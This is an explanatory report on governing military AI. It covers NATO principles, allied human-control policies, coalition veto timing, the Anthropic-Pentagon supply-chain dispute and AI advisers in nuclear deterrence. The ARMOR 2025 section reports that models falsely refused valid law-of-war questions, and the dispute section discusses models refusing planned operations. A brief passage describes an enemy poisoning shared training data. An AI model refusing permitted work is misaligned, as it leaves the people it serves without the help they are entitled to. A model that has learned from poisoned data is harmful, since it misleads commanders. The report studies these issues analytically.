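NATO adopted its Principles of Responsible Use in October 2021 as part of its first AI strategy. Allies committed to follow them for any AI they develop or consider deploying:

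- **Lawfulness:** allies develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law.
- **Responsibility and accountability:** they apply "appropriate levels of judgment and care", and a human is clearly responsible.
- **Explainability and traceability:** the right people can understand and review a system. An investigator might need to know, for example, which images a targeting model learned from.
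- **Reliability:** allies test a system for explicit, well-defined uses.
- **Governability:** people can notice when a system misbehaves and step in.
- **Bias mitigation:** allies take active steps to reduce unintended bias in systems and data.

Every NATO principle except lawfulness has a close counterpart among the five principles that the US Department of Defense adopted in 2020. NATO calls its list a "baseline" that leaves existing national and international obligations unchanged.

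NATO kept all six principles when it revised the strategy in 2024. The NATO Innovation Fund's *Responsible Investment Strategy 2026* (2026), which guides its investments in start-ups, includes them as an appendix. NATO also has a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board to turn the principles into practical tools. The board is a forum for allies and cannot take a national weapon out of service.

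### What governability requires in practice

Suppose an ally builds a drone that finds armoured vehicles and sends their positions to an artillery unit. To make the drone governable, the engineers must first write down what it is for, perhaps finding armoured vehicles by day in open country. They then need a way to notice when it goes wrong. If the drone reports 60 tanks in a valley where yesterday's flights found four, the software should warn someone. The software can also compare new images with those it was trained on and raise an alarm when they look too different.

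The warning has to reach a person with the time and authority to act on it. That person might cut the drone's feed to the guns or order it home. The engineers also need to decide what the drone does if its radio fails and nobody can give it orders.

The principle lets each ally decide how many false reports justify suspending the drone. One could suspend it after two and another after twenty. The principle also doesn't specify who in a coalition may switch the drone off. That could be its owner, the coalition commander or the ally whose troops depend on it.

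The words "unintended behaviour" set a further limit. If the owner deliberately sets the drone to report every pickup truck as a military vehicle, the drone is behaving as intended. An ally who thinks this reckless would have to object on other grounds, probably that the attacks would be unlawful.

### How allies describe the human role

The UK Ministry of Defence's policy *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) does not rule out AI in weapons, but it requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in any weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets. That can mean supervising the weapon in real time or setting its limits beforehand. The UK Government has told the UN that it has no fully autonomous weapons, by which it means weapons that lack such involvement or operate outside human responsibility. By this definition, a weapon that finds its own targets is not fully autonomous if setting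 its limits before launch is enough human involvement for the context.

France makes a similar distinction. In 2021 a military ethics committee set up by its armed forces ministry separated fully autonomous lethal weapons, which France rejects, from lethal weapons with some autonomous functions that stay under a commander's authority. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed in Geneva to outlaw lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command.

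Japan has published a more detailed procedure. The Ministry of Defense's *Guideline for Responsible AI Application in Research and Development* (2025) requires a legal and policy review before a project starts if the AI's output would affect a destructive function. The ministry cancels projects that fail. Those that pass face technical reviews before design approval, before testing and before operation. Other projects rely mostly on self-assessment.

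| Country | Human role | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | "Context-appropriate human involvement" | Weapons that identify, select and attack targets without it |
| France | Human judgement, under a commander's authority | Fully autonomous lethal weapons |
| Germany | Human control and a responsible chain of command | Lethal weapons completely outside both |
| Japan | "Appropriate level of human judgment" in a responsible chain of command | Lethal autonomous weapons "completely without human involvement" |
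| United States | "Appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" | No type of weapon in advance |

The four allies that rule out some weapons mostly rule out ones that few armies would want. None of their four wordings clearly forbids a drone that searches a town for anyone holding a rifle, if a commander chose the town and limited the flight to 20 minutes. Each government would have to decide whether the commander's choices before launch were enough, and two governments using the same words could decide differently. Australia seems to leave at least as much room. The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes Australia's position in Geneva as permissive in form and notes that Australia was not among the 42 states that called for "meaningful human control" in September 2025.

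Japan's procedure also has gaps. It covers research and development, so it gives little guidance on how commanders should use a system in war. A program that ranks targets but isn't connected to a weapon might count as low-risk and avoid the legal review, even though officers could rely on it to decide whom to attack. The Japan Times points out that ministry officials screen the ministry's own projects.

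### Caveats, vetoes and separate orders

Coalitions had to manage legal and ethical differences long before AI. One method is the national caveat, a restriction that a government places on how a coalition commander may use its forces. In Afghanistan, some governments largely confined their troops to one region. Caveats can frustrate commanders, but commanders know about them when they make their plans.

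A government can also post an officer, often called the red-card holder, to the coalition headquarters with authority to refuse a strike on its behalf. A refusal normally withdraws only that country's aircraft, bases or other support, and the commander may give the target to someone else. Where an alliance needs wider political approval, one government may be able to keep a target off the list altogether. In the 1999 Kosovo war, France opposed attacks on bridges in Belgrade.

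Each country also keeps its own rules of engagement. When two pilots from different countries see the same truck on a joint patrol, one might be free to fire while the other has to call headquarters.

The Convention on Cluster Munitions shows how a treaty can let allies with different rules fight together. Its members may fight alongside countries that use cluster munitions, but they may not use the weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when they alone control the choice of munition. A treaty on autonomous weapons could include a similar clause, which would let an ally join the treaty without leaving a coalition led by the United States.

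These arrangements work best when it is clear which country is doing what. Under the general law of state responsibility, a state that knowingly helps another break the law may be responsible too. A government whose drone supplied the coordinates for an unlawful strike may therefore be responsible even if another country carried out the strike.

### Lin-Greenberg's warning

Lin-Greenberg (2020) argues in *Allies and Artificial Intelligence* that AI would make allied operations and decisions harder. Some allies would have the technology and others would not, so a few might end up doing most of the fighting. He compares this to Kosovo, where many NATO members had few precision-guided munitions and a small number of countries carried out most of the air campaign.

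Allies would also have to share more sensitive data. They often exchange finished intelligence reports, which can hide how they got the information. But training and running an AI system may take large amounts of raw images and intercepted signals, which can reveal what a country's sensors can and cannot detect. Shared data could also spread an enemy's sabotage. If the enemy broke into the least protected ally's files and labelled military sites as civilian, software trained on those files across the alliance might repeat the error. An enemy might also fake a commander's voice to send false orders to troops who don't know their foreign superiors well.

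Lin-Greenberg's main argument about decisions is that allies need to consult each other and AI gives them less time to do it. Allies may also trust the technology to different degrees. He cites a 2018 survey in which 13 per cent of respondents in Japan said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States and 43 per cent in Turkey. A survey of the public about AI in general is weak evidence of how officers would treat a particular targeting system, but it gives some reason to doubt that officers from different allies would all treat it alike.

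Lin-Greenberg thought allies could overcome these problems, partly because NATO had faced something similar. Before 1978, analysts expected the Soviet Union and its allies to need 30 days to prepare an attack, which gave NATO about a week to decide on a response. Soviet modernisation cut the preparation time to 14 days and NATO's decision time to four. NATO responded by giving senior commanders more authority to order defensive measures, improving its communications and holding more exercises. He suggested that allies again delegate some decisions in advance, but warned that junior commanders might then use force in ways their governments did not want.

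### One coalition strike, step by step

Lin-Greenberg describes an American exercise in which a space sensor detected a simulated enemy ship, the network sent another sensor to identify it, and software chose a destroyer to attack it. A hypothetical coalition strike on land could follow the same steps. In this coalition, the strict state from the earlier threshold example attacks only above a probability of 0.95, and the middle state attacks above 0.8.

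1. **At 0 minutes,** a coalition satellite spots a vehicle in an orchard but cannot identify it. Software asks the nearest drone, which belongs to the strict state, to take a closer look.
2. **At 2 minutes,** the drone films the vehicle. The software gives a probability of 0.85 that it is a missile launcher and marks a farmhouse 150 metres away.
3. **At 3 minutes,** the software recommends an attack by the middle state's rocket artillery. The coalition commander agrees, subject to any national veto.
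4. **At 4 minutes,** the strict state's red-card holder receives an alert. She needs six minutes to watch the video, check her government's caveats and consult a lawyer.
5. **At 7 minutes,** the artillery has to fire, because the launcher will probably leave a minute later. The red-card holder won't have an answer until minute 10.

The strict state would not attack at 0.85, but here an ally is attacking, using the strict state's video. The strict state's traditional veto covers only its own weapons, so its red-card holder can object only if her government has also reserved a say over how allies use its video.

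Even if it has, the coalition must decide what her silence means at minute 7. If silence counts as consent, the middle state fires and the veto has no effect. If it counts as refusal, the launcher gets away and may later fire at the strict state's own troops. A slower headquarters would have given her more time but would have missed the launcher. In this case AI has made possible a kind of strike that the veto procedure was not designed for, rather than taking away a veto she used to have in practice.

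The strict state could write its caveat into the software beforehand, so that nobody could use its video to support an attack when the probability is below 0.95. At minute 3 the software would look for more evidence instead of recommending an attack. If the middle state's drone arrived at minute 5 and its view from another angle raised the probability to 0.97, the artillery could still fire in time. If no second drone was available, the coalition would lose the target, and the strict state would have accepted that loss in advance.

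A national caveat written as numerical limits covers only the situations its drafters foresaw. It might set a minimum probability and a distance from houses but make no exception for a white flag. A software update could also change what the caveat permits, since a vehicle that scored 0.93 last week, below a minimum of 0.95, might score 0.96 today. The caveat also has to stay attached to the data. If a planner in another headquarters copies the coordinates into a shared target list without it, an ally may attack without knowing about the restriction.

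Conditions are even harder to attach to training data, because the strict state can stop sending video but can't easily remove what a shared model has already learned from earlier video.

The number of targets matters as well as the speed. If software produces 300 a day, a red-card holder who spends four minutes on each would need 20 hours to review them all. Her government could send more officers. It could also have her check only the targets that the software marks as sensitive, but then the software would partly determine when she can use her veto.

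Sharing software can also make an ally's second opinion less useful. Suppose two countries' systems each mistake 10 per cent of civilian trucks for launchers. If their errors are independent, only 1 per cent of the trucks will be misidentified by both systems. If both countries run the same model on the same video, both systems will misidentify the same 10 per cent, and a commander may mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

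### What later practice has shown

Events have supported the warning about speed. Japan's Defense Ministry studied the American and Israeli war with Iran and concluded that AI was helping US forces choose targets and make decisions faster. Jiji Press' *Japan Defense Ministry Stresses Importance of AI Use* (2026) quotes an official warning that cooperation would be difficult if Japanese forces could not keep up. The ministry had a reason to stress the danger of falling behind, because it was preparing to revise Japan's security strategy, but its worry is close to the one Lin-Greenberg described. The ministry still wants humans involved and has not explained publicly how they would keep pace.

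Sharing data seems to have been easier than he feared, at least for allies willing to use an American platform. Maven already has users from NATO countries. A common platform avoids many problems with incompatible formats, but Tinline (2026), in *UK's armed forces can keep control of their AI kill switch*, warns that using American technology reduces sovereignty. France's work on Arcadia suggests that some allies would accept extra effort to avoid depending on American technology.

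Allies' policies may also be converging toward fewer restrictions. British officials were considering dropping a requirement that humans always choose targets, and other NATO countries were debating similar changes, according to Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026). One British official said that "our adversaries won't care about having a human in the loop". If all the allies relaxed their rules, coalitions would have fewer vetoes to manage, but their agreement would not show that the relaxed rules were right.

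Outsiders can't tell how often a national veto has come too late, because coalitions seldom disclose their vetoes or when officers made them.

### Whether broad principles conceal disagreement

Critics say that governments can agree on words like "appropriate" because each expects to interpret them for itself. When Britain published its policy in 2022, the campaign group Article 36 welcomed its recognition that some weapons would be unacceptable but complained in *New UK Government position on "autonomous weapons"* that it lacked detail. The 2026 debate in London supports the critics' view, because Britain might be able to let weapons choose their own targets without changing the phrase "context-appropriate human involvement". An ally that relied on the phrase to predict British behaviour could be badly wrong.

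Common principles also do little to keep an ally committed when its policy changes. The United States had promoted responsible military AI under the previous administration but declined to sign the outcome document at A Coruña in February 2026, as Grantland and colleagues note.

Supporters reply that the principles give allies a common set of questions for testing and training. NATO wants a network of test centres that can judge whether an AI system meets them. A centre might run target-recognition software on a set of video clips and report how many civilian vehicles it wrongly lists as targets, and how many launchers it misses, at each threshold. Each ally could then use the same results to choose its own threshold, without repeating the test or revealing its reasons. Something similar already happens outside NATO, where Japan's guideline uses a toolkit published by the Pentagon to show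 its engineers how to check for bias, unreliable results and unfamiliar data.

This is a good reply for reliability and much of governability, where engineers can measure most of what matters. It is weaker where allies disagree about who is a lawful target, because they would label the test clips differently, as with the white flag. A joint test could still expose that disagreement if the centre recorded each country's labels separately instead of averaging them. Exercises could also show whether there is enough time to use a veto. If the coalition in the orchard example had rehearsed the strike, its commander would have found out beforehand that the red-card holder needed six minutes and had only three.

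## Whether governments or developers set a model's limits

A company that trains a general-purpose language model shapes which requests the model will carry out, whereas an arms maker leaves its customers to decide where to fire a shell. The company usually trains the model with civilian customers in mind, and the resulting tendencies remain when an army installs it. A government can therefore end up arguing about the use of force with its supplier as well as with other states.

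The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes both trained and contractual limits on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions, monitors the commercial version for harmful activity, and has customers agree to a usage policy. In Claude Gov, the version for national-security users, the monitoring only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy for the Pentagon is purely contractual, because Anthropic cannot enforce it technically or directly see how the Pentagon uses the model.

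Limits trained into a model can block a user's request, whereas limits set by contract may not. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the commercial version of Claude, which refused some staff prompts until Anthropic helped adapt it to the agency's work. An officer who used Claude Gov in a way that broke the usage policy would probably still get an answer, and Anthropic might never find out.

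### How Anthropic became a "supply chain risk"

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's Claude in 2024. The Pentagon cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 awarded it an agreement worth up to $200 million. Throughout this period, Anthropic's usage policy prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and mass surveillance of Americans. The prohibition on autonomous warfare was stricter than American policy, which permits some autonomous weapons.

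In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for those two purposes. When Hegseth met the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February 2026, he called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February.

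The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon and others up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation about an hour later and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. He signed the formal determination on 3 March, and Anthropic received it on 4 March. That same day Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had written the risk assessment, emailed Amodei about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

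Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two laws. One, section 3252, concerns the risk of an "adversary" sabotaging or subverting a national-security system. The other, a 2018 law on federal supply chains, covers manipulation by "any person". The California court temporarily blocked the government's measures in March. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges did not want to manage the military's access to AI during an active conflict.

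On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims in California. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misapplied section 3252. On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as having "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, so the courts could reach different results on the two designations. But they disagreed about the Pentagon's motive, as the majority thought it had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because the company had campaigned for AI regulation.

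On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would rehear the case.

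### The government's case

The government mainly argues that it should have the authority to decide, because voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary, but neither can dismiss Amodei. If every supplier could choose which lawful operations its product may support, the armed forces would have to fight under rules that differ from company to company. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that the President and the defence secretary must balance the competing risks.

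The Pentagon also argues that a supplier able to change its model is a danger in itself. Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Taken literally, this claim is weak, because Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it cannot access, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. The appeals court's majority relied on a more gradual risk, that the model's behaviour could change from one version to the next. Anthropic trains each new version, and the military "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". Planners who depend on one version for rescue missions might find that its replacement refuses part of the work. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing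 operations to fail.

Two episodes made the Pentagon more suspicious. In the first, an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Media reports in the court record connect this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to that use. In the second, according to Michael, Anthropic offered exceptions to its two prohibitions if officials telephoned for permission in real time. If so, a commander would understandably not want a mission to depend on that call.

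### The company's case

Anthropic's case rests partly on technical knowledge. Amodei told the Pentagon that the proposed limits came from his company's understanding of how its models behave and fail, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On this view, the limits were like the maximum speed an aircraft manufacturer publishes, and the Pentagon remained free to choose its operations and to buy another model if Claude did not suit them. Amodei repeatedly offered to help it switch.

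He objected to mass surveillance for a different reason, arguing that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. An analyst may lawfully read one person's public posts, but software could read everyone's and combine them with other records. Permission for "all lawful uses" would then include activities that legislators had never considered.

Anthropic could also point to inconsistencies in the government's behaviour. Shortly before Hegseth called the company's product a security risk, he had threatened to compel the company to supply it. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that by May the administration was looking for ways to use Mythos, Anthropic's most powerful model at the time, against cyber threats. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the September ruling, thought the 2018 law was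 aimed at deliberate subversion and did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

### Where the two cases conflict

Lin and Anthropic both accepted that the Pentagon may choose another supplier. The legal dispute is about whether it may also label the supplier it rejects a security risk. The larger disagreement is about whether a company should ever restrict a lawful military use. Anthropic gave two reasons for its limits. One is technical and would disappear if Claude became reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. The other is that giving up the limits would contradict Anthropic's "deeply held values", which better test results would not necessarily change.

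The government also weakened its own case by conceding in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Every developer shapes its next version through training, so this risk does not distinguish Anthropic from its competitors. A company that accepted "all lawful uses" and then quietly trained its own preferences into the model would be harder to catch than one that put its limits in the contract. The Pentagon could reasonably reply that a company that has refused once is more likely to build a refusal into its next model. But Lin found no articulable basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage Claude, and the Pentagon tests each version before using it.

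American public opinion does not settle who should set the limits. *New Poll* (Rocco, 2026) reports a March 2026 survey of 2,200 US adults, in which 75 per cent agreed that decisions to use lethal force should involve meaningful human judgement and not be left entirely to AI, and 76 per cent were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance of Americans. The survey's sponsor, Americans for Responsible Innovation, is an advocacy group whose president had urged Congress to investigate the designation. The question about lethal force did not specify who should guarantee the human judgement, so people who trusted Hegseth to do it and people who trusted Amodei could both have agreed.

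### ARMOR 2025 and its American answer key

One way to decide whether a model is fit for military use is to test it against military rules. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) built such a test from three American texts: the Pentagon's Law of War Manual, a Marine Corps training document on rules of engagement, and the Joint Ethics Regulation, which covers the official conduct of Defense Department personnel. They extracted individual rules and had Claude, GPT and Gemini models turn them into multiple-choice questions. People then checked that the source supported the marked answer and that the other options were wrong. The final set has 519 questions in 12 categories, including civilian harm, detainees and accurate reporting.

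Each question has three options, so guessing would score about 33 per cent. The researchers say they tested 21 models, and they list average scores for 20. A selection shows the range:

| Model | Average score | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 | 95.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 95.4% | 0% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 93.1% | 1.1% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 92.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen 3 Next 80B | 82.4% | 1.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 81.1% | 0% |

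Only six models refused any questions, at rates from 0.4 to 1.7 per cent. Johns and colleagues call these false refusals, because every question concerns a valid rule. They suspect that words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" triggered some models' filters against violence. Real orders might cause more refusals, since the researchers kept violent content out of the questions. The count may include garbled answers, because any response other than A, B or C counted as a refusal. Most of the models were small or old by late 2026, so the scores are weak evidence about the strongest current systems.

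A high score is also limited evidence of a model's judgement. One question describes a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians but bring a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the strike may proceed only if the expected harm is not excessive and the force takes feasible precautions. Most governments would accept that answer, but the model can give it without deciding whether 15 deaths are excessive, which is where officers and states disagree.

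Other answers are more distinctively American. The answer marked correct for a question on self-defence allows force more intense than the hostile act, provided the force does not exceed what is required in nature, duration and scope. A state whose rules of engagement demanded the least force possible might choose another option. If a question about a white flag were written by the same method, the correct answer would be that the flag signals a wish to negotiate, and the French reading would be marked wrong. As with the white-flag video clips, a model's score would depend on which country's officers marked its answers.

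The American answers also change over time. When the Pentagon reversed its position on the presumption of civilian status in 2023, a model that had learned the previous edition of the manual became wrong on that point. "Aligned" in a test like this means consistent with a particular government's rules on a particular date. Such a test is useful to the Pentagon, which has to know whether a model will follow its rules, but it cannot show that the rules are right. Johns and colleagues leave doctrine from other countries to future work.

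The treatment of refusals raises the same problem as the Anthropic dispute. A developer might train a model not to help an autonomous weapon hunt people. If American doctrine allowed the mission, a test built this way would count the model's refusal as an error, even though the developer intended it.

### What an ally inherits with a foreign model

A European army that buys an American model to summarise drone video and suggest targets also gets behaviour that engineers trained for other customers, and perhaps a usage policy it had little power to negotiate. Hegseth could threaten Anthropic with American law. A European defence minister has no comparable power over a company in San Francisco, but could refuse to buy its model.

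A contract for "all lawful uses" would remove the developer's restrictions but would not settle which country's law applies. The Pentagon might consider it lawful to attack a tanker carrying an enemy's oil for export, while an ally considered it a crime. If the model had learned the American view, the ally's officers would themselves have to catch any suggestion to make such an attack. A model could also refuse a task that the ally's parliament had expressly authorised.

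The ally also becomes exposed to decisions in Washington. In March 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products from its systems within 180 days. An ally using Claude through a platform it shared with the Pentagon could have lost access over a dispute it had no part in. An ally with its own contract would have been safer. According to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the Justice Department told the California court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon.

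The supplier government's leverage depends partly on where the model runs. If it runs in an American company's data centre, the US government might be able to order the company to cut off access. If the ally has a copy on its own computers, with no connection to the developer, the copy should keep working. But the ally would still need permission to receive the next version, and the old one would become less useful as the enemy changed its vehicles and decoys.

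Developers have less control over who uses a model that anyone can download, but their training still shapes how it behaves. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, refused to answer some ARMOR questions about the law of neutrality, perhaps because questions about borders and sovereignty are politically sensitive. An ally planning to use such a model in a crisis over a neutral country's airspace would want to know about these refusals beforehand.

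Allies can reduce these risks by writing their own answer keys, testing every new model version against them, and keeping a second supplier ready. All three measures cost money, and a second supplier helps less if it is subject to the same foreign government. Building a model at home would remove that government's leverage, but the ally would still have to agree with its own developer on which lawful uses the model should refuse.

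## Why deterrence doctrines ask different things of AI

Deterrence means preventing an attack by convincing the enemy that it would fail or lead to unacceptable losses. The enemy has to believe the threat, but a nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out might well destroy the state that made it. States have dealt with this problem in different ways, so an AI system that advises a government in a crisis has to follow that state's doctrine.

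### Kahn's ladder and Schelling's climbers

In 1965 the American strategist Herman Kahn described escalation as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a mild crisis up to all-out nuclear war. Leaders could climb one rung at a time and stop to bargain. The ladder is convenient for programmers because it turns a crisis into a list of options. But rivals may place the same act on different rungs. One side might jam a satellite to protect its troops from conventional missiles, while the other side depends on that satellite to detect a nuclear attack.

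The economist Thomas Schelling explained how a threat can work even when nobody would rationally carry it out. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two mountain climbers roped together. Neither can believably threaten to jump, since both would die. But one of them can move closer to the edge, where he might slip, and the other may give in to stop him. This threat is more believable because the climber has given up some control over whether he falls.

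Engineers normally try to remove every chance of accidental escalation. A government that follows Schelling's logic wants its enemy to fear such an accident, so it might not want a system that everyone knows to be perfectly reliable.

### Five doctrines in the same crisis

The United States has never promised not to use nuclear weapons first. Its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review said it would consider using them only in "extreme circumstances", to defend its own vital interests or those of its allies and partners. The review left those circumstances vague so that an enemy could not calculate how far it could go without risking a nuclear response.

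Russia's nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows the use of nuclear weapons in response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. One of its principles is to keep enemies unsure about the scale, time and place of a nuclear response.

China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. India made a similar promise in its 2003 doctrine, with an exception for biological or chemical attacks, and threatens massive retaliation for any nuclear strike. India's defence minister said in 2019 that future policy would depend on circumstances. Pakistan has refused to rule out first use because India has stronger conventional forces, and it has built short-range nuclear missiles to deter an invasion.

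Suppose each of these states, or an ally in the American case, faces the same crisis. A nuclear-armed enemy has invaded by land and broken through the main defences. It has not used nuclear weapons, but its mobile missiles are leaving their bases.

| State | First use | Deliberate risk-taking | What an AI adviser faithful to the doctrine would recommend |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Possible in extreme circumstances | Some, through a vague threshold | Reinforce the ally, put bombers on visible alert and avoid naming a trigger for nuclear use |
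| Russia | Possible against a critical conventional threat | High, with unpredictability as a principle | Issue a nuclear warning, move warheads where satellites can see them and prepare a limited strike |
| China | Ruled out | Low | Fight conventionally, hide the missiles and prepare to retaliate only after a nuclear attack |
| India | Ruled out, except after biological or chemical attack | Low before a nuclear attack | Counter-attack conventionally and repeat the threat of massive retaliation |
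| Pakistan | Possible against an invasion | High | Move short-range missiles forward and warn that a further advance could trigger their use |

The recommendations are inferences from public statements. War plans are secret, and leaders may depart from doctrine under pressure. Even so, testers could not judge the five advisers against the same set of correct answers. An Indian adviser that proposed Pakistan's response would be seriously flawed. If Pakistan installed a model that always advised patience and India found out, Indian generals might conclude they could safely advance further.

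The doctrines also depend on sensors to different degrees. Russia's doctrine lists reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border as a possible ground for nuclear use, so software used to assess that information helps determine whether the condition is met. China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first seems to need no such assessment unless China launches on warning, an ability the Pentagon says it is developing. China would then fire before the enemy's missiles arrived, so a false warning could lead it to strike first while believing it was striking second.

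### Misreading a rival's precautions

A system may also follow its own state's doctrine correctly but misunderstand the rival's. Suppose intelligence analysts put the chance that a rival is about to attack at 5 per cent. The rival would disperse its mobile missiles from their bases in 90 per cent of real attacks. It also disperses them as a precaution in a fraction f of the crises in which it has no plan to attack. When satellites see the missiles leave, the chance of attack becomes:

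(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × f)

If a cautious rival disperses its missiles in 30 per cent of the crises in which it does not attack, then in 1,000 crises it would disperse them 285 times only to protect them and 45 times before an attack. About 14 per cent of dispersals would therefore precede an attack.

Now suppose the system's own side disperses its missiles in only 5 per cent of the crises in which it plans no attack. If the system assumes that the rival does the same, it reports a chance of attack of about 49 per cent. The satellite picture and the arithmetic are correct, but the estimate is wrong because the system treats the rival's ordinary precaution as a strong sign of attack.

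A government that reads "49 per cent" may raise its own alert level, which the rival's software then has to interpret. A state that promises not to strike first must be able to retaliate after absorbing an attack, so it has a strong reason to disperse its forces early. A system trained on a different doctrine could classify this defensive step as the state's most threatening behaviour.

The assumption is hard to correct because there are so few crises to learn from. If the rival had dispersed its missiles in three of ten observed crises that ended without an attack, a standard 95 per cent confidence interval for f would run from about 7 to 65 per cent. The chance of attack could then be anywhere from 7 to 41 per cent. A system that displayed only "14 per cent" would hide most of that uncertainty.

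Schwartz and Horowitz describe a similar case from the Cold War: VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that estimated the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it selective data that tended to confirm their beliefs about American aggression. The program's bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when Soviet forces raised their nuclear readiness in response to a NATO exercise.

That same year, a Soviet warning system falsely reported several American missiles. According to War on the Rocks, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer, suspected a malfunction, partly because there were so few missiles and partly because ground radars had not picked them up. He was drawing on his understanding of how Americans would start a nuclear war, and the system in the example lacks that kind of knowledge.

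### What an early wargame found

The American research organisation RAND used a wargame in its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* to explore how autonomous systems might affect conventional crises. Players signalled resolve by giving their systems more or less autonomy, and the speed of the systems led to unintended escalation. RAND also concluded that crewed forces might deter better than uncrewed ones, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate.

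These findings are now mainly of historical interest. RAND called the work exploratory, and today's AI systems interpret language much better than those of 2020. The finding about speed remains more relevant than the others, because faster software makes that problem worse.

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* reports a later set of crisis simulations, held in early 2023 and designed as a randomised trial, in which a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategy. This result differs from RAND's but is compatible with it, because CSIS studied how people respond to uncertainty about a rival's AI, whereas RAND's players had autonomous forces that could act before anyone stopped them.

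### Whether automation makes a nuclear threat stronger

Schwartz and Horowitz tested Schelling's idea in Britain. They described a Russian invasion of Estonia in 2030 to 800 members of the public in September 2023, to about 1,060 more in February 2024, and to 117 Members of Parliament in October 2024. Everyone first read an ambiguous warning from Vladimir Putin that NATO should not use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia, and then an explicit threat to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO did so. People kept control of the launch in one version of the threat, while in the other an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected the NATO attack. Each member of the public read one version, and the MPs read both in random order.

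Making the threat explicit changed public opinion in the first study. The share who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line rose from 35 to 56 per cent, and support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 per cent.

The public put the probability of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher when a machine would decide than when Putin would, and 20 per cent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 11 per cent. The second study used milder wording that did not say a computer would make the final decision. People still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to back down was no longer statistically significant.

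Automation made almost no difference to the MPs' estimates of the chance of nuclear use, which averaged 34 per cent after the ambiguous warning, 38.5 per cent after the human-controlled threat and 39 per cent after the automated one. Yet their support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower under the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs felt less certain of their estimates because nobody can reason with a computer, or that they thought an automated threat would make backing down easier to justify to voters.

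The experiments give some support to Schelling's argument, but they probably overstate the effect of automation. Participants read that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* that a real government would have to convince its enemy of that and would be tempted to bluff. They call the effects "meaningful but modest" and say NATO countries should never build such a system. Explicit threats also increased public support for British military spending, so even a successful threat might leave Russia facing a stronger opponent.

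The Soviet Union built a nearly automated launch system, called Dead Hand or Perimeter, to guarantee retaliation rather than to back an invasion. If its sensors detected a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory and it had lost contact with the leadership, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker, who still had to act before any launch.

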